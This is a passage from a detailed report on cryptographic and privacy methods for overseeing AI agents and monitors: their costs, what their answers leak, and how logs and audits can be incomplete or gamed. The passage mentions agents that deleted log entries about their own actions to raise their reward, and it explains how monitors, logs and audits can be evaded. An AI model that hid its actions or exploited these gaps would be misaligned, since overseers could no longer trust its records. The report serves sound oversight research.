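About a third of the conditions that Rhodes examined needed judgement, and some rules, such as a ban on unsuitable advice, depend on it almost entirely. Checking such rules requires interpreting language, so in practice the checker is often another language model. Without protection, it can classify a message as "allow" or "block" in a fraction of a second. A TEE that includes a GPU barely slows it down, but proving its output takes tens of times as long as running the checker unprotected, and MPC can take thousands of times as long.

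### Why neural networks are difficult to protect

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies large tables of numbers (matrices) and applies functions that involve more than addition and multiplication. The model uses each parameter about once per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 130 trillion multiplications to read 4,096 tokens.

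On an unprotected computer, these multiplications take most of the time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) review 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and explain that, with cryptography, the model's other functions take most of the time instead. Under MPC, the parties can multiply two matrices with a single exchange of messages, but the other functions need many. One of these is softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it calculates *e*², *e*¹ and *e*⁰ and divides each by their sum, which gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The parties can't calculate exponentials directly on shares, so they typically approximate the curve in pieces, using a simple polynomial for each. Selecting the right piece without learning the number takes the same kind of secret comparison as the joint spending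 limit.

Even handling decimal places is difficult. If the parties store 1.25 and 2.50 as the whole numbers 125 and 250, the product is 31,250, which stands for 3.1250 and has four decimal places instead of two. They have to remove the last two digits, but they can't see those digits because each party holds only a random-looking share of the product.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up such steps with keys prepared in advance. Two servers add a random mask to a secret number and reveal the result, from which they learn nothing about the original. Each server then applies its key to the masked number and obtains a share of the right polynomial, without learning which one it is. In BERT-base, an older model with 110 million parameters, softmax took 160 milliseconds, compared with 356 in SIGMA, a similar system from 2024. Cutting off digits now takes longer than softmax, at 204 milliseconds.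 But every number needs its own mask and keys, which work only once, so the keys take up a lot of space.

Proofs have a similar imbalance. A checker can test a large matrix multiplication at a few random points instead of repeating it. For softmax and similar functions, the prover usually has to show that each input and output appears in a table of correct values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion of these table lookups when a model with 32 billion parameters processes 16,384 tokens. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training rather than of a model's answers, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion parameters.

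A proof also needs exact arithmetic. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests in a batch. Proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer version that always gives the same result. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had the same top-ranked next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An organisation that wants to prove its monitor's verdicts would have to run the integer version from the start and measure that version's error rate.

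### The newest measurements

Ma and colleagues tested MPC with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two GPUs, one for each server. One pass through the model, which processed 64 tokens and produced one, took 10.6 seconds, plus 6.6 seconds to generate 160 gigabytes of keys. One pass is enough for a monitor that answers in one word, but a chatbot needs a new pass for every token of its reply.

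Larger models are difficult to run under cryptographic protection. According to Das and colleagues, SIGMA reached 13 billion parameters in 2024, and no system with conventional cryptographic protection has run a larger model, except for designs that use only part of the model for each token. They project that one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model would take SIGMA about 115 seconds, with 58 gigabytes of messages and 1.4 terabytes of keys. Other methods would take several minutes to several hours. Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages, but one such system needed 52 seconds per token on four GPUs when it processed 32 requests together, and about 28 minutes for a single request.

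Proofs have improved much faster. The often-quoted proof time of just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters comes from zkLLM, a system published in 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) retested zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, and a proof took 388 seconds. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still judged proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters to be prohibitively slow. Two systems made this judgement out of date in November.

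Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove an entire run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as this system per parameter and token. One reason is that Solberg's system works with 31-bit numbers, which fit into a single machine word, while zkLLM uses much larger ones. With these smaller numbers, the proof must also rule out wrap-around in the arithmetic.

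Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other system, FlashProve. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. That averages about 9 seconds per text, although a full batch takes nearly four minutes. By default, a proof covers only the token that the model ranks highest after the text. One token is very little for a chat reply but could be enough for a monitor that answers "allow" or "block".

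*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving random samples of the model's normal calculation instead of using the integer version. The default settings are meant to catch providers that switch to a cheaper model, so they can accept a response even if almost half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering the share that can be wrong to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also still slow, with one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters taking 450 seconds.

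Confidential GPUs, which extend a TEE's protection to the graphics processor, are much faster than the enclave without a GPU that Schnabl and colleagues used. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared runs with and without protection on the same server, with Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Protection reduced throughput by 1–3% when they configured the software carefully, and by 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful. They found that calculations on the GPU ran as fast with protection as without it. The delays came from operations that involve the host computer and from encrypted traffic between GPUs. Large batches spread the host delays over many requests, so a monitor that judges one message at a time would probably lose more than 3%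 of its throughput.

| Protection | Model and text | Hardware | Unprotected run | Protected run | Proof, messages or keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU (Asad and Grunseid) | Large language models | Nvidia B200, Intel TDX | 100% throughput | 97–99%; 60–70% with standard software | – |
| Proof (Solberg) | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | About 2 s | 92.5 s | 141 MB proof |
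| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 400 billion parameters (16 billion active), 1,024 tokens | 1 H100 | About 0.1 s | About 9 s, in batches of 24 | 19 MB proof |
| MPC (Ma and colleagues) | 110 million parameters, 128 tokens | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | Under 0.1 s | 1.15 s | 0.9 GB messages, 14 GB keys |
| MPC (Ma and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | Under 0.1 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB keys, plus messages |
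| MPC (SIGMA) | 7 to 13 billion parameters, one pass | GPUs | Under 0.1 s | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB messages, 255–419 GB keys |
| MPC with three servers (PUMA) | 7 billion parameters, one token | 20 Gbit/s network | Under 0.1 s | 164 s | 2.1 GB messages |

The unprotected times are estimates. Those for the two proof systems come from the published ratios, which Song reports as 71 to 93 for FlashProve. The estimate for MPC is based on Das and colleagues, who state that even a model with 70 billion parameters needs only tens of milliseconds per token.

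The table can't be used to rank the systems, because the texts range from 64 to 4,096 tokens and the times don't all cover the same steps. The times for SIGMA and for Ma and colleagues exclude key preparation, while PUMA's time covers the whole process. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems in their review and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

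The methods also protect different things. MPC hides the message from the servers that judge it, but Ma and colleagues assume that the model is public and that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude. A proof shows others that the agreed model gave the answer, but it hides nothing from the organisation that runs the model. Both November systems deal with the case where the client already knows the message. FlashProve keeps the model's parameters secret. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model, so they suit models that anyone can download. A confidential GPU can hide both the message and the model from the machine's operator, as long as nobody breaks the hardware's security.

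### Blocking, same-day review and audits

A monitor that blocks actions in real time can't take much longer than the second or so that an agent needs to write a response. Among the methods that protect a large model, only confidential GPUs are fast enough. MPC is borderline for a small classifier such as BERT-base. It took 1.15 seconds in the test, but Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance connection. A model of that size will also miss much that a current language model would detect. For a rare and important action, such as a very large payment, an organisation might accept a delay of one or two minutes, which would make a proof possible too.

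If the review only has to be ready the same day, capacity matters more than delay. One GPU could produce about 930 of Solberg's proofs in 24 hours, each covering a text of 4,096 tokens and costing 6.4 cents. The MPC system by Ma and colleagues could judge 1,000 short messages in about three hours, but the keys would total 160 terabytes. Sending them at 9.4 gigabits per second, the speed Das and colleagues use in one of their estimates, would take about a day and a half. MPC is therefore realistic for a few dozen difficult cases a day, but not for every message.

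Proofs are most affordable when an auditor checks only a sample of decisions. Suppose a monitor makes 100,000 decisions a month and an auditor selects 1% of them. At Solberg's speeds, generating the 1,000 proofs would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64, and the auditor could verify them in just over five hours on one processor core. The other 99,000 decisions would remain unproved, as in the sampling scheme that Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest for small models.

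*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a kind of evidence that takes much less computation. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals only those along one path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But the revealed values include some of the model's parameters, and one path is much weaker evidence than a proof of the whole calculation.

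### Who watches for misuse when the provider can't read the requests?

Companies that offer AI models usually scan requests for signs of misuse, such as fraud or attempts to build malware, and investigate suspicious accounts. Confidential inference hinders this because it also hides the requests from the provider. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". As a partial remedy, they propose controlling who has access, limiting the number of requests, and checking outputs when the system reveals them to an authorised service.

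Customers have reasons to want such secrecy. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. The Canadian AI company Cohere introduced confidential inference in September 2026, at no extra charge. It runs each customer's model on confidential GPUs, in a deployment that no other customer uses. According to Cohere, neither its staff nor the cloud provider can see customer data, and every response comes with an attestation report. Cohere also plans to publish the software so independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. If these claims are true, Cohere's staff can't read a suspicious conversation even after something has gone wrong.

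Other providers have offered or planned similar systems. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs outlined a design in which a server gives decryption keys only to machines that started with approved software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that they called it "just a sketch of our research".

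Monitoring is still possible if the monitor runs inside the sealed environment. Omega's supervising program already does something similar for agents. The monitor could send the provider only an alarm, or it could block the request. But alarms are often wrong, as Llama Guard 3's were in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Normally a person could read the message and correct the mistake. If nobody outside may read it, the provider has to either trust the monitor or ask the customer to disclose the conversation.

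A monitor inside one customer's deployment also can't compare that customer's requests with anyone else's. If several accounts each request one harmless-looking part of an attack, each sealed monitor may approve the part it checks. Confidential inference adds another silo around each customer's requests, which the provider could previously see together.

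## What do the permitted answers still reveal?

MPC, zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs can keep records hidden while a check runs, but somebody receives an answer at the end. The usual definition of security for MPC allows participants to learn the answer and anything they can work out from it and their own inputs, so computing the average of two people's salaries counts as secure even though each person can then work out the other's salary.

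An average reveals less about each person when it covers more people. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022), prompted by surveys of the gender pay gap in Boston, uses a realistic salary distribution to calculate how much learning the average salary reduces an attacker's uncertainty about one person's salary. The uncertainty falls by less than 5% with five other participants who don't cooperate with the attacker, and by about 1% with 24. An attacker who takes part gains nothing by entering a particular number, because participants can subtract their own contribution from the result.

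Joint checks between organisations often have fewer participants. Each of the three firms with a shared spending limit, for example, could work out the sum of the other two figures from the total. Researchers measure such leaks in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes or no when both answers are equally likely. If each figure is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, it contains about 6.6 bits. According to *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026), the sum of two such figures reveals 0.72 bits about each of them on average, the sum of five reveals 0.16, and the sum of ten reveals 0.08. Some sums reveal much more than the average. A sum of 0, for example, shows that the other two firms have both spent nothing.

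### How much is in a yes or no?

Wu and Gong prove that each answer from another department's sidecar reveals at most 1 bit about that department's records. Ten answers can therefore reveal up to 10 bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 possibilities. Their encrypted count of confidential items reveals less, because a count over ten items has only 11 possible values, from 0 to 10. It therefore reveals at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. A count above zero is enough to block an e-mail, but the sender can't tell from it which item to remove.

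These limits describe how much information is revealed, not how sensitive it is. A count of 10 shows that all ten items are confidential. A single "no" about Titan may be the one fact a competitor wants.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the answer is correct but doesn't lower the limit on how much the answer can reveal. Wu and Gong call their theorem about the zero-knowledge mode "Privacy Amplification", but it gives the same 1-bit limit as the theorem about plain answers.

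### When the same question comes up again

The 1-bit limit applies to each query separately. Wu and Gong acknowledge that a malicious sidecar could learn more by adapting its questions to earlier answers. They mention adding noise and limiting queries as remedies, but leave both, and a formal analysis, to future work. A query limit is awkward for oversight because every action an agent takes may need a check. Once the agent has used up its quota, it must either wait or act unchecked.

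Repeated answers can leak information even if nobody is trying to learn anything. Suppose the three firms check their limit of 100 after every purchase and reveal only whether they are over it. Firm A has spent 35, and the latest check shows that the total is within the limit. It then spends another 5, and the next check shows that the total is over. If the other firms bought nothing in between, firm A now knows that they have spent between 61 and 65 together. Two one-bit answers have almost revealed the total that the firms accepted a slower protocol to keep secret.

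A related problem, known as differencing, affects counts. Suppose a compliance office asks how many of a department's 41 employees have complained about an AI agent, and the answer is 7. A second count that leaves out one employee gives 6, so that employee must have complained. A rule against publishing figures on small groups would allow both counts, because both groups are large.

Baccarini and colleagues also examined pairs of averages that share only some participants. Protection was best when half of the other participants stayed and half were new. The second average then added about 30% to what the first had revealed. Overseers can rarely arrange this because the same banks or hospitals usually take part each time. When one joins or leaves, the change in the total can expose its figure.

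### Adding noise and keeping a budget

Differential privacy is the main defence against differencing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the standard definition. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ by one record, *M* a calculation that includes random noise, and *E* any set of possible results. Then *M* is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

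The number δ is zero or very small and allows for rare exceptions. When δ is zero, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A count can meet this limit if a random number of typical size about 1/ε is added to it. With ε = 1, the compliance office might receive 8 and 6, or 6 and 7, and could no longer be sure from the difference whether the employee complained.

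The value of ε also limits how sure an attacker can become. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the employee complained can reach at most 73% after seeing a count with ε = 1. With ε = 10, the limit is above 99.99%. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) notes that the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to 1 safe. But there is no standard way to choose the value. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) suggest that the data holder first decide what odds an attacker may reach, then convert them into ε.

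When several queries use the same records, their values of ε add up to a total that researchers call a privacy budget. Ten queries at 0.1 each use up a budget of 1. (The same addition across hundreds of bits weakens the guarantee for the fingerprints that Gill and colleagues developed.) A checker that wants a new count every day for a year on a budget of 1 can use only 1/365 for each, so the noise averages about 365 in either direction. More refined accounting can reduce the noise considerably, but the budget eventually runs out. The data holder must then stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

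Queries about separate records don't add up in this way. If each daily count covers only that day's payments, a year of counts weakens the guarantee for any single payment no more than one count does. But an agent that makes payments every day appears in all the counts, so its overall behaviour is much less well protected than any one payment. Liu and colleagues face the same problem with chatbot users. Their guarantee covers one conversation, and they leave open the problem of protecting everything a user has written.

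### Why noise can hide the violation

An overseer often wants to find a single bad action, but differential privacy is designed to make the result nearly the same whether or not any single record is included. Suppose that one record makes the difference between a violation and none. With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy limits the probability that a checker raises an alarm when there is a violation to e^ε times the probability of a false alarm, whatever algorithm the checker uses. If the checker accepts false alarms in 1% of cases, it can detect the violation at most 2.7% of the time with ε = 1, and at most 20% of the time with ε = 3.

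The limit doesn't apply in the same way when the noise protects only the data used to train a detector, since the finished detector can examine new events without noise. But it still has to learn what a rare violation looks like from a few examples. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on a network-attack detector trained across ten simulated participants. With ε = 1, the overall F1 score fell from 0.954 to 0.738, but detection of rare attacks suffered more. The detector caught 52.5% of the 80 samples of attacks with shellcode (code that an attacker runs after breaking in) and one of five worms (20%). With ε = 3, it caught 80–100% of the worms.

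Five worms are too few to give a reliable rate, and Tory and colleagues describe the result as specific to their set-up. They combined the noise with an averaging method that guards against corrupted updates by giving little weight to unusual ones, and they suspect that this method also filters out some of what the participants learn from rare attacks. Poor settings can also make noise look more harmful than it is. Before they adjusted the learning rate to the noise, the F1 score at ε = 1 was 0.007.

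*DPMon* (2025), a system for querying records of network traffic, has the same problem with rarely visited websites. Its estimates of how many people use a site are much less accurate for obscure sites than for popular ones. This is intentional, because a visit to an obscure site reveals more about the visitor. Unfortunately for a checker, an agent may be sending customer data to one of these obscure sites.

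### Trends without the individual cases

Noise is much less of a problem when a checker wants to know about trends. Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues built, summarises what people use chatbots for, which could help a provider notice common kinds of misuse. It groups similar conversations, adds noise to each group's size, and skips the groups that then appear too small. It uses noisy counts to pick the most frequent keywords in each remaining group. A language model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone.

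In tests on public chatbot conversations, Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a similar system without privacy protection. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the other system's topics. It covered 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5. Language models judging the summaries still preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time. A reader could easily find such a report convincing without noticing that most of the topics are missing.

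With more data, much stronger protection is possible. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. The researchers kept the total ε at or below 0.04, helped by random sampling, which makes it uncertain whether any particular conversation is in the data. They identified more than 800 groups of conversations, from pictures in Brazilian football shirts to floor plans, without anyone looking at a prompt or an image. Noise prevented precise comparisons of users' wording, and the researchers dropped all groups with fewer than 50 conversations. That rule is sensible for studying trends, but it would also remove a misuse campaign of 40 conversations.

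Some AI companies publish similar summaries without a formal guarantee. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, instructs language models to leave out personal details, drops small groups and has another model review the summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. The test assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and already knew a user's age, gender and one symptom. In the worst case, the attacker recovered the user's disease from 65% of the chats with almost no wrong guesses. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% when there were 100,000 other chats, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms. In a separate test, the reviewing model flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease.

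Anthropic reported that outside auditors had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who add conversations to expose someone else's. They also attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, which is far too high for a meaningful formal guarantee. Even so, with Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's confident guesses were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. Noise can evidently help in practice even when the formal guarantee is weak, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

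### Who asked, about what, and when

A check can also leak information outside its answer, sometimes through the protocol itself. *BlindStep* (2026), an MPC protocol for reasoning over two parties' data, comes with a formal list of what it reveals. Besides the answers each party is allowed to see, the list includes public settings, such as the length of the output, and one bit that shows whether any row of data was too long for the space reserved for it. Leaks from preparing the data add to these. With such a list, the parties can decide what they are willing to reveal before they run the protocol.

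The traffic also leaks information. Gopalakrishna points out that the trading firm's gateway and anyone watching the network can find out which agent asked about which predicate, when and how often. A burst of limit checks therefore reveals that the firm is trading. The software refuses to produce a proof for an order above the limit, so when no proof arrives, the risk agent can guess that the order was too large. The gateway's log names the predicate and both agents for every check, so anyone who can read it can later see much of the same pattern.

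Gopalakrishna names three countermeasures but tests none of them:

- **Padding** adds dummy checks so that busy and quiet periods look alike. Going by Gopalakrishna's timings, one dummy limit check per second would take well under half an hour of processor time a day, but it could also add 86,400 meaningless entries to the log.
- **Batching** holds checks back and sends them in groups. This hides the exact timing but delays the orders. Gopalakrishna did measure a form of batching intended to save time and space. Combining 16 statements in one proof halved the verification time, at the price of a less detailed log.
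- **Private information retrieval** lets someone look up a database entry without the database's operator learning which one. The server usually has to process the whole database for every request, which becomes expensive as the database grows.

An overseer may not want the traffic to be completely hidden, because a sudden burst of checks may be the first sign that an agent is out of control. Padding meant to hide such bursts from competitors could also hide them from the overseer.

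## How does a checker know that the data are true and complete?

Suppose firm C enters 20 instead of 50 when the three firms check their joint spending limit. The total comes to 95, below the limit of 100, when it should be 125. The multiparty computation gives the wrong answer even though it ran correctly. A zero-knowledge proof about the false figure would also be valid, and a federated check or a checker in a TEE would approve it. Leaving out a purchase of 30 would have the same effect but would be harder to discover, because there would be no record to compare with other evidence.

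### Tying a proof to the original record

The trading firm's proof covers only the committed amount, which may differ from the amount in the firm's order system. Gopalakrishna describes three ways to improve source integrity.

The preferred arrangement places the program that makes the proof next to the order system. The order system signs the commitment, and the agent never handles the amount, so it cannot change it. Alternatively, the order system gives the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment, and a program on the agent's side makes the proof. This is easier to introduce but less secure, because the agent sees the amount.

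Neither arrangement tells a distant checker which program produced the commitment. The third remedy therefore runs that program in a TEE and adds an attestation. Sending the attestation alongside the proof would not be enough, since someone could pair a genuine attestation with a different proof. Gopalakrishna ties the two together in both directions:

- The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the predicate and its version, the order, and the gateway's one-time number.
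- The prover includes a hash of the attestation in the data used to calculate the proof's challenge.

Verification fails if anyone replaces either part. The team that owns the policy also signs the measurement of the approved program, so an agent can't substitute its own.

Gopalakrishna tested this construction only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone could work out. The test shows that the steps fit together, but not that they are secure. The overhead on real hardware is also unknown. The attestation would add several kilobytes to a 608-byte proof, and every new version of the program would need a newly signed measurement.

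Even on real hardware, an attestation would identify only the program, not the data it receives. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own, so the order data must pass through a host computer that may tamper with them. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the order system directly into the enclave, with the means of recognising the order system built into the measured program. The host could then delay or block the data but not alter them. Gopalakrishna has specified this connection but not measured it.

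Even then, the proof shows only what the order system contains. An entry may be wrong because an employee typed the wrong amount, or because the agent itself wrote it, as in Rhodes's example of the consent field, and the proof will still be valid.

Claims about the physical world are harder still to verify. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced on 9 November 2026, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent says its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. With £2.4 million from the British research agency ARIA, CCTI wants to develop attestations that bind data to their sources, and proofs that build on these attestations without disclosing the data. It hypothesises that this would benefit negotiations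 between agents. One difficulty is that a sensor's signature on its readings doesn't show that the sensor was installed on the right chimney.

### Passing an audit on familiar data

Genuine data can also mislead a checker if the organisation under audit knew them in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its secret model performs well on an auditor's test data. The paper shows that a model could pass with over 99% accuracy and still score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. In its example, an insurer that saves money by refusing claims could pass an accuracy audit with a model that refuses nearly all of them.

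Fairness audits failed in the same way. Some models treated men and women almost equally on the audit data, but afterwards their decisions depended almost entirely on sex. The proofs were all correct, and the company didn't swap models after the audit, so checking each answer against the committed model wouldn't have helped. Common statistical tests didn't detect the manipulation either. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, but preliminary results suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

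Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six have no protection, and the other three are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their descriptions suggest.

A sound audit requires test data that are independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues achieve this by having the company commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data. The company makes the proof after that. Suppose the auditor wants the model's error rate to be at most 5%. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor could accept up to 7% errors in the test, and a model with a true error rate above 9% would have at most one chance in 1,000 of passing. With 40,000 cases, the accepted test error falls to 6% and the true error rate in this guarantee falls to 7%. The test cases have to resemble those the model will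 handle in use, and the auditor needs new ones for the next audit if the company has learned the old ones.

This order of events is not enough to verify claims about training, because the company chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues found that a model certified as differentially private can protect some people's data much less than certified. They suggest that everyone in the dataset could sign their own record, and the company could then prove that each record came from a different person. It is still unknown how to do this efficiently or whether it would stop other kinds of manipulation.

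### Invented entries in a private comparison

Private set intersection (PSI) lets each party decide what to put on its list. If the possible entries are few enough to list in full, a party could enter all of them and learn everything on the other party's list. False lists can also distort the result. When banks compare lists of suspicious accounts, one bank could protect a fraudster by leaving out an account, or cause trouble for an innocent customer by adding one. In over-threshold PSI with a threshold of three, an address is revealed if at least three institutions list it, so if one institution invents an entry, only two others need to have seen that address.

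Even protocols that are safe against cheating parties accept such lists. Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore add a check in *Authenticated Private Set Intersection*. Each party announces in advance a Merkle root, which is a short fingerprint of its whole list. During the comparison, the party supplies evidence that each entry belongs to the list with that root, and the protocol stops if any of the evidence fails.

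The check is meant to stop a party from changing its list after the announcement. It can't show that the list was true, so entries invented before the announcement would pass. An older variant, authorised PSI, has a trusted authority sign the entries, but it covers only one party's list and requires an authority that both parties accept.

The authenticated comparison took about two seconds for two parties with 65,536 entries each, which is slow compared with ordinary PSI. Most of that time went to checking the evidence. The evidence also includes a hash of every entry. Unless each hash is computed with a secret random value, the other party may be able to identify easily guessed entries, such as account numbers, which would defeat the purpose of PSI.

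### Actions that never reached the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates integrity, which means that nobody has altered a log's entries, from completeness, which means that no entry is missing. In its invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's log for March contains three e-mails with attachments, and all its signatures are valid. But the firm's mail gateway, which every external e-mail has to pass through, shows four from the agent's account.

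Their proof resembles the argument about twins. In one version of March, the agent sent three approved e-mails. In another, it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a checker who reads only the log can't confirm the firm's claim, however well the signatures protect the entries. One unapproved e-mail from the agent is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the independent record of approvals is complete. The fourth e-mail doesn't yet disprove it, because a person may have sent that e-mail from the agent's account.

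A tamper-evident log with chained fingerprints, like the trading firm's, can therefore show that nobody has changed or reordered its entries since a certain time. Even this requires someone outside the organisation to hold a recent fingerprint, because an operator that controls the whole log could otherwise rewrite it from the beginning. For this reason, a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes that independent parties keep records of agents' actions. The chained fingerprints do not show that the log is complete, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

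Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and inventions into the log that an agent's own software kept. Checking the chain of fingerprints detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. An entry can also contain too little to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received.

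Zhao and colleagues recommend a second, independent record for every important type of action, kept by a system such as the mail gateway. In their example, different teams of one firm keep the records. When several organisations are involved, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the audit trails consistent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Two firms whose agents contact each other directly may have no such operator.

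### Refusing to act without a record

Another approach is to let an agent act only after a record has been saved. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that approves or rejects agents' tool calls. The service saves each decision in a tamper-evident log before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent's software blocks the action.

In 70 test runs, Shaw deliberately crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system while the system handled 155,946 requests. The software sending the requests kept its own list of the decisions it received, and every decision on that list was also in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs with this weaker setting, crashes erased seven decisions that had already been sent, yet every log still passed verification. If one of those decisions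 had approved a $450 refund, the money would be gone, and an auditor would find no record of the decision and no visible gap in the log.

The log records what the service decided, which may differ from what the agent did. In the main test, 287 logged requests never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. An auditor who finds "allowed" in the log therefore can't conclude that the action took place.

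Saving the decision took about 45% of the server's time per request when traffic was light. On a laptop, the service could typically handle 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. That would be enough for dozens of agents that each act once a second. By default, an action goes ahead when the service is unavailable, and the agent's software records the gap. The customer can change this setting so that the action is refused instead.

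Refusal by default also covers only actions that go through the service. If an agent can reach the payment system by another route, the actions it takes that way will not appear in this log. A similar gap can arise when organisations each verify proofs themselves. Gopalakrishna points out that a dishonest one could verify a proof, act on it and never log it. One remedy is to require a signed receipt in a shared log for each verification.

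### Estimating what every log missed

When several incomplete logs exist, a checker can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, borrows a method called capture-recapture. In its simplest form, it takes the numbers of actions in two logs, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the number *m* that appear in both:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

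Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the 80 actions in the first, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all actions, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

Theodoro tried a more elaborate version on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that forwarded the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to just under the 90% minimum set in advance. The method also relied on a record of the system's final state, such as which files and orders existed at the end. Without that record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

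The estimate is valid only under six conditions, which a checker must verify from the design of the system. One is that the chance of losing a log entry must not depend on the action it records. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose entries a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the result gave no sign of the error. An agent that hides its violations would cause this kind of loss. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries about their own actions, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward.

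Even a correct estimate gives only the number of missing actions. A checker who learns that eight are missing still doesn't know which agent took them or whether any of them broke a policy.

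## What happened when institutions tried this outside the laboratory?

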